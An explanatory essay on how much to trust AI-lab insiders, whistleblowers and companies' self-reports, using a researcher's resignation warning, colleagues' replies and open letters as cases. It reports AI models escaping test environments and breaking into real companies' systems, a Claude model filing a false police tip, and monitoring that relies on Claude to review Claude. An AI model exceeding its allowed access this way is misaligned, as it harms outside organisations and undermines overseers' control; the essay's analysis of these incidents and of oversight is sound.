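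The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raises a different doubt. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) says that Coxon already feared AI when he entered the industry and that effective altruists helped him choose when to speak. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and part of it regards an AI catastrophe as one of the greatest dangers people face. Goertzel grants that Coxon is technically skilled and that his fear seems heartfelt. He accuses Coxon of being biased and stage-managing the warning, but he does not accuse him of lying.

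Godden and Walton require critics who make an allegation to support it with evidence, and Goertzel offers some. For Coxon's earlier ties, he cites a fellowship and a scholarship, but his source for the scholarship is another group's reading of foundation records that no longer seem to be public. Even if both are real, money from a movement's donors does not show what the recipient believed. Coxon's plans to be an advocate are better documented, because he has stated them openly. In a Time article that The Bhutanese reprinted, he said he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of where AI is heading, and to tell people "what the world will look like".

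There is also some evidence that the warning's release was planned. According to paddo, sceptics noticed that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and that three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. Paddo takes this for a press embargo, in which journalists see a story early and hold it until an agreed time. That seems right, and the timing shows that Coxon wanted an audience, but people use embargoes for true stories as often as for false ones.

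But if Goertzel is right about the earlier conviction, Coxon's word is weaker evidence, though the conviction doesn't count against what he said. Like the nurse who is quick to accuse, a researcher who already expected disaster may report fear among senior staff even when there is little, perhaps because he spends his free time with people who share his views and mistakes nervous jokes for admissions of fear. His report should therefore raise a reader's estimate of that fear less than a neutral colleague's would, and a strong enough bias could leave the estimate unchanged. To lower it, a critic would need some evidence that the staff are not afraid.

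Goertzel's account does more to weaken an inference that many readers drew from the resignation itself. When a programmer with no particular opinions sees what a lab is doing and leaves in horror, his change of mind suggests that he saw something horrifying. His leaving suggests much less if he was already horrified when he joined. Coxon's resignation may still be some evidence, since he stayed in the industry for three years first. He told Axios that he finally left because models were getting harder to monitor just as the pressure to win increased.

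### What his colleagues confirmed

Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He estimated the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

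This supports Coxon's report directly, since nobody is better placed than Hubinger to say what Hubinger believes. His admission that there is no plan is even more useful, because he runs the work in question and the admission is unlikely to have pleased an employer about to go public. The 10 per cent figure is a forecast and, as The Next Web stresses, a personal estimate rather than a measurement. Hubinger appears to disagree with Coxon on the judgement. Both think the danger is real and the race hard to leave, but Coxon concludes that Anthropic is behaving irresponsibly and Hubinger that it is doing its best. More facts about the company might not settle that, because they may differ over what a responsible company would do in its place.

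Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing AI models, posted in a personal capacity. Nolan quotes him as writing that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This supports what Coxon had written about executives and senior researchers. Marks's full phrase was "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, reasonably asks which outcomes those would be. It is easier to find people who share a belief when it is loosely defined. Marks also agreed that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals, which supports the factual part of Coxon's judgement.

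Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called the account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). This adds his name in support of the account, but the endorsement is too short to show which details he would defend.

After Coxon denounced Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," as quoted by Paddo. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time to catch up* (2026) reports that he had argued the day before that slowing down by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he says that "for too long the industry lied" about AI risks. That fits Coxon's claim that executives are calmer in the press than in private, although their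 fear was never entirely secret. In 2023, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both signed a public statement on the risk of extinction.

Amodei agrees with Coxon about the danger and the need for a slower pace, but not about the remedy. Coxon wrote that the situation might call for a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei's proposal, in paddo's account, explicitly allows training and technical progress to continue. Amodei's phrase "much more than I disagree" also doesn't commit him to the view that Anthropic has acted irresponsibly, and it would be odd if it did.

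These people had all read Coxon's thread before they answered, but each was describing his own beliefs or those of people he works with, so together they make the report much more credible than Coxon could alone. Zeteo collects similar posts from other companies. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was worried too, but wrote that he did not know what probability to put on literal extinction.

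The replies don't show how common the belief is. Staff who thought Coxon was wrong had little reason to say so in public, and those who agreed had just seen a colleague attract an enormous audience. Surveys are a better guide. Nolan cites one from 2022 by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. That is half Hubinger's figure, and the survey was not limited to the leading labs, but it suggests that the worry extends well beyond the people who replied to one thread.

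None of this shows that the belief is true. If Coxon reports that his colleagues are afraid and twenty of them confirm it, that is good evidence of their fear. It is evidence about AI only to the extent that they would be less afraid if AI were safer, and some of them might not be. As Benthall observes, fear of such a catastrophe helped to motivate many of the labs' founders, so the belief came before most of the evidence. People who share it have often read the same arguments, and when they have, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions.

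The more specific statements in the replies are better evidence of danger than the fear is. Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence. Marks says that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that models from several developers have recently broken out of secure test environments and into real companies' systems. People in their jobs are in a position to know these things. Outsiders don't have to rely on Marks's word about the break-ins, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced such incidents that summer.

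## How far can AI-lab insiders and whistleblowers be trusted in general?

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious the risks are. They added that the companies had only weak duties to share any of this with governments and none to share it with the public, so employees were among the few people who could hold them to account. Eleven of the signers, TIME reported, were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two came from Google DeepMind.

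The letter is right about access, since outsiders cannot try an unreleased model or read its test results. But knowledge within a company is spread among thousands of people, each of whom sees only part of it. Coxon, for example, trained models but did not work on alignment. Companies also keep secrets from their own staff. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, employees could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues the company had admitted to the project. An employee who describes a project they were not admitted to may be repeating a rumour.

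Insiders' knowledge also goes out of date. Six of the seven people who signed the letter by name had left the company they were warning about, while four of the five current employees signed anonymously. The public therefore hears mostly from former employees when it wants a name it can check. How much this matters depends on the claim. Benjamin Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40 per cent at the end of 2025 to 94 per cent by September 2026. Somebody who left a lab at New Year would have had a badly outdated view of AI's mathematical ability by the autumn, but could still say reliably how managers had handled a complaint.

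### Who is free to speak?

The signers also wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. OpenAI's exit agreements were the best-known example. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later signed the letter, had refused and believed he had given up his shares.

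Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anybody's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Piper then obtained company documents and published *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024). The documents confirmed that former staff had described the terms correctly and that the company had wide powers to cancel their equity or stop them from selling it. Altman had signed the papers that created those powers, which casts some doubt on his claim that he had not known about the clause, though people do sign long documents without reading all of them. The documents did not show that OpenAI had ever used the powers. The company soon dropped the terms and released former employees from their promises.

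The former employees were about as well placed as a witness can be, since they were describing a document the company had given them. Their accuracy is little evidence of how well they would predict the effects of a new model.

The signers had a further complaint, that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them were legal. Legislators have met this in part:

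- **California:** SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if nobody has broken a law. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and it protects reports to the authorities or inside the company. A pretraining researcher who posts on X would probably fall outside it on both counts.
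- **US Congress:** Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill covers employees and contractors whatever their role, and prevents companies from making them sign its protections away.
- **European Union:** since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It protects former employees and contractors too, but anyone who goes to the public usually has to have tried the authorities first, unless the danger is imminent.

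These rules make it safer for insiders to talk to a regulator than to the public. Most of the public will therefore keep hearing from former employees, or from current ones whose employers do not object to what they say.

### If it were true, would an insider have said so?

People also draw conclusions from insiders' silence. For example, they assume that if models were doing something alarming, somebody at the lab would have told us. Walton has a separate scheme for this, the argument from ignorance, in which a claim is presumed false because it would be known if it were true. With insiders, the inference works only if somebody at the lab would know, be able to speak, and be heard.

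On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a case. The police did not know about this until Anthropic told them, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News's *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told them on 7 October. Anthropic published its own account on 9 October.

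For more than eleven weeks, anyone who concluded from the lack of reports that Claude had sent the police no false tips would have been wrong. The evidence was in the police site's records, marked as spam. Perhaps nobody at Anthropic had noticed, or somebody had and the company was slow to disclose it. Outsiders could not have told which, because they would have heard nothing in either case.

In another case, clearly no insider knew what had happened until months later. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found this only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Anthropic had already disclosed three similar break-ins on 30 July. It found those in a review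 it began because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident nine days earlier, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

Insiders' silence is weak evidence that nothing happened, even when conditions for speaking out are fairly good. Suppose an insider has an 80 per cent chance of knowing about an incident, an 80 per cent chance of being able to speak if she knows, and an 80 per cent chance of being heard if she speaks. The news would then get out only about half the time. If nobody would invent the incident, a listener who starts out thinking it 50 per cent likely should lower his estimate only to about 33 per cent when he hears nothing. Silence is much stronger evidence against something that hundreds of people would have to know about for years, such as a secret branch of the company, than against something recorded in one log file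 among millions.

### Pay, conviction and publicity

Money gives most insiders a reason to keep quiet or to praise their employer. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company whose staff include "IPO hopefuls" as well as believers in its mission. An employee who owns shares could lose money by saying something that frightens customers or regulators, even if no contract forbids saying it.

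Other motives can lead insiders to overstate problems. Someone with a grievance may describe an ordinary dispute as a scandal, and someone building a career as a campaigner may exaggerate to attract an audience. Strong beliefs can also bias a sincere report, as Goertzel suspected in Coxon's case.

Another objection is that warnings serve as advertisements. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies seeking enormous investments need their technology to seem enormously powerful, that nothing sounds more powerful than technology that could end civilisation, and that such technology could surely handle routine office work. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, accepts that the risks may be real and says that the warnings help to sell the product "intentional or not".

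Insiders deny it, as Coxon did in his resignation thread. The Right to Warn signers had said that money pushes companies the other way, towards avoiding oversight. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose his shares to stay free to criticise is better evidence than any denial. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, still takes Coxon to be sincere.

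The phrase "intentional or not" makes Serazio's charge easier to defend but less damaging, because a warning that helps sales may still be honest. Its value as evidence falls only if people would issue it whether or not they saw any danger. That is more likely when the warning flatters the company, such as a claim that its next model may be too powerful for humanity to control, than when it does not, such as a report that a small model bothered a murder inquiry. Listeners therefore have good reason to discount flattering warnings more heavily, particularly when they come from an executive with shares to sell.

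### How often are insiders right?

The best-known study of who exposes corporate wrongdoing is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They examined 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17 per cent of them, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. In 82 per cent of the cases where the employee's name became known, the employee was fired, left under pressure or was given different duties as a result. In health care, where whistleblowers can claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries.

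This shows that insiders find things that official watchdogs miss, and that more of them come forward when the law pays them to. It does not show that their accusations are usually true. The economists wanted a sample of genuine frauds, so they left out lawsuits that courts had dismissed or that companies had settled for small sums. The figure of 17 per cent would therefore be the same however many false accusations employees had made. A listener needs to know what share of employees' accusations turn out to be true, and nobody has measured that for AI labs.

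Forecasts, at least, have been partly checked against results. Todd compared predictions with 18 months of AI progress and found that nearly everyone had underestimated it. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events) underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. In December 2024, the typical forecast among more than a thousand published AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open mathematics problem until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. According to Todd, a listener would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen.

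The leaders' success is partly due to access. Chief executives who predict next year's models have seen the ones in development and help decide when to release them, so they are partly reporting what they already know. Luck may also have played a part, because anyone who always predicts fast progress will look wise when progress is fast. Outsiders also did well on some forecasts. When Epoch AI, a research group, checked an earlier set of forecasts for 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the actual score was 40.7. The forecasters went badly wrong only on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they guessed 20 percentage points too low.

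*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, compared the company's staff with the public. Of the staff who answered, 91 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 per cent of US adults. More than half the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of US workers. A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that 1,334 staff and 10,980 members of the public were polled in August, and that the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

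Anthropic's staff may expect more of AI because they see more of what it can do. Among people who use AI at work, 59 per cent of the staff and 26 per cent of the public said that it cut some tasks to a quarter of the time or less. But people who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations. In mathematics, at least, events since August have fit the staff's expectations better than the public's.

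Lambert accepts that lab researchers have been "right again and again" about what AI would be able to do, and admits to having made worse predictions. But Lambert disagrees with the many insiders who expect self-improving AI to make progress explosive and the systems impossible to monitor. Lambert expects much smaller returns, because people still have to make decisions and share out computing power, and because models that are superhuman at mathematics and programming remain weak at other things, such as creativity. Lambert also thinks that life inside the labs distorts judgement, and describes people there as working with "a religious energy". The evidence for this is mainly the impressions of friends who work elsewhere.

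The argument about self-improvement is the stronger of the two, and it fits Botting's comparison of a reliable source to a barometer. A good record supports new claims only if they are like the old ones. The insiders correctly predicted that models would get better at tasks as companies spent more on training them, so their predictions about next year's test scores deserve weight. They have no record on what happens once AI runs the research, or on extinction, because neither has happened yet. On those questions, a listener has to look at the reasons the insiders give.

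### What do a thousand signatures add?

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the signers asked for the means to slow this research if it ever becomes necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown.

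The statement's claim that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" is plain testimony. Nobody is better placed than a chief scientist to say what the company believes, so two or three such signatures would have been enough to establish it. The next claim, that AI may develop faster than people can understand or control, is a cautious forecast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the statement, observes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the statement's wording let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed but said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be needed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction, complained that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean today's security problems when some signers meant extinction.

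So a signature shows agreement with the mildest reading of the text. Mowshowitz goes further and concludes that many lab employees are "terrified". Some signers added comments that sound that way. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, wrote of a "deadly race" and said that survival depended on slowing it. But the evidence for terror comes from those comments, and the number of signatures doesn't add to it.

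The signers had also been exposed to the same influences. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, which led it to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). At Anthropic, Amodei leads the staff through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that they jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests", according to a Washington Post article summarised in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes a count of 546 signers at Anthropic, or 9.8 per cent of its staff, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and DeepMind. Once Amodei had signed, outsiders could learn very little from the five-hundredth signature from Anthropic.

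Agreement between rival companies is stronger evidence. OpenAI's chief scientist does not attend Amodei's talks and has seen the results of different experiments. However, signing carried little risk, because both companies endorsed the statement. The thirteen people who signed the 2024 letter were criticising their employers, and six of them withheld their names because they feared the consequences. Their signatures are better evidence of strong concern than most of the thousand later ones. The 96 per cent of staff at the three companies who did not sign *Pacing the Frontier* did not necessarily disagree with it. Some may not have heard of it in time, and Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people.

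### The company as a witness

A company describing its own models' behaviour is also an insider giving testimony, so the same questions apply. It is very well placed to know, because it holds the records. Its honesty is harder to judge, because it has a product to sell and regulators to reassure. Admissions such as the false tip are therefore more credible than the reassurances that come with them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact", but it does not name the organisations involved, partly at their request, so outsiders can rarely check.

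The Philadelphia police found the tip in the site's records and confirmed that it had gone no further, which supports Anthropic's account of both the event and its effects. They considered the event more serious than Anthropic did, and reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". An organisation affected by a company's mistake is well placed to check the company's account, but only if the company tells it where to look.

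Even an honest company can be wrong about itself. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the one from January. It then searched 481 million, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no further cases as serious. The second search was thorough, but it relied partly on a Claude model to recognise misconduct by Claude models. If the reviewer shares a blind spot with the models it reviews, searching more transcripts will not reveal that blind spot.

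Outside evaluators with access to the records can make up for some of this. They are in a position to know, they do not own the company's shares, and they may look where its staff have not. Anthropic found the January break-in because it was preparing material for METR, which had not yet read any of it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident that happened while it was testing Claude Mythos 5. But evaluators are witnesses too, and they usually need the company's permission for access. Before relying on a report that found no problems, a reader should find out who chose the transcripts and whether the company could have blocked an unfavorable report.
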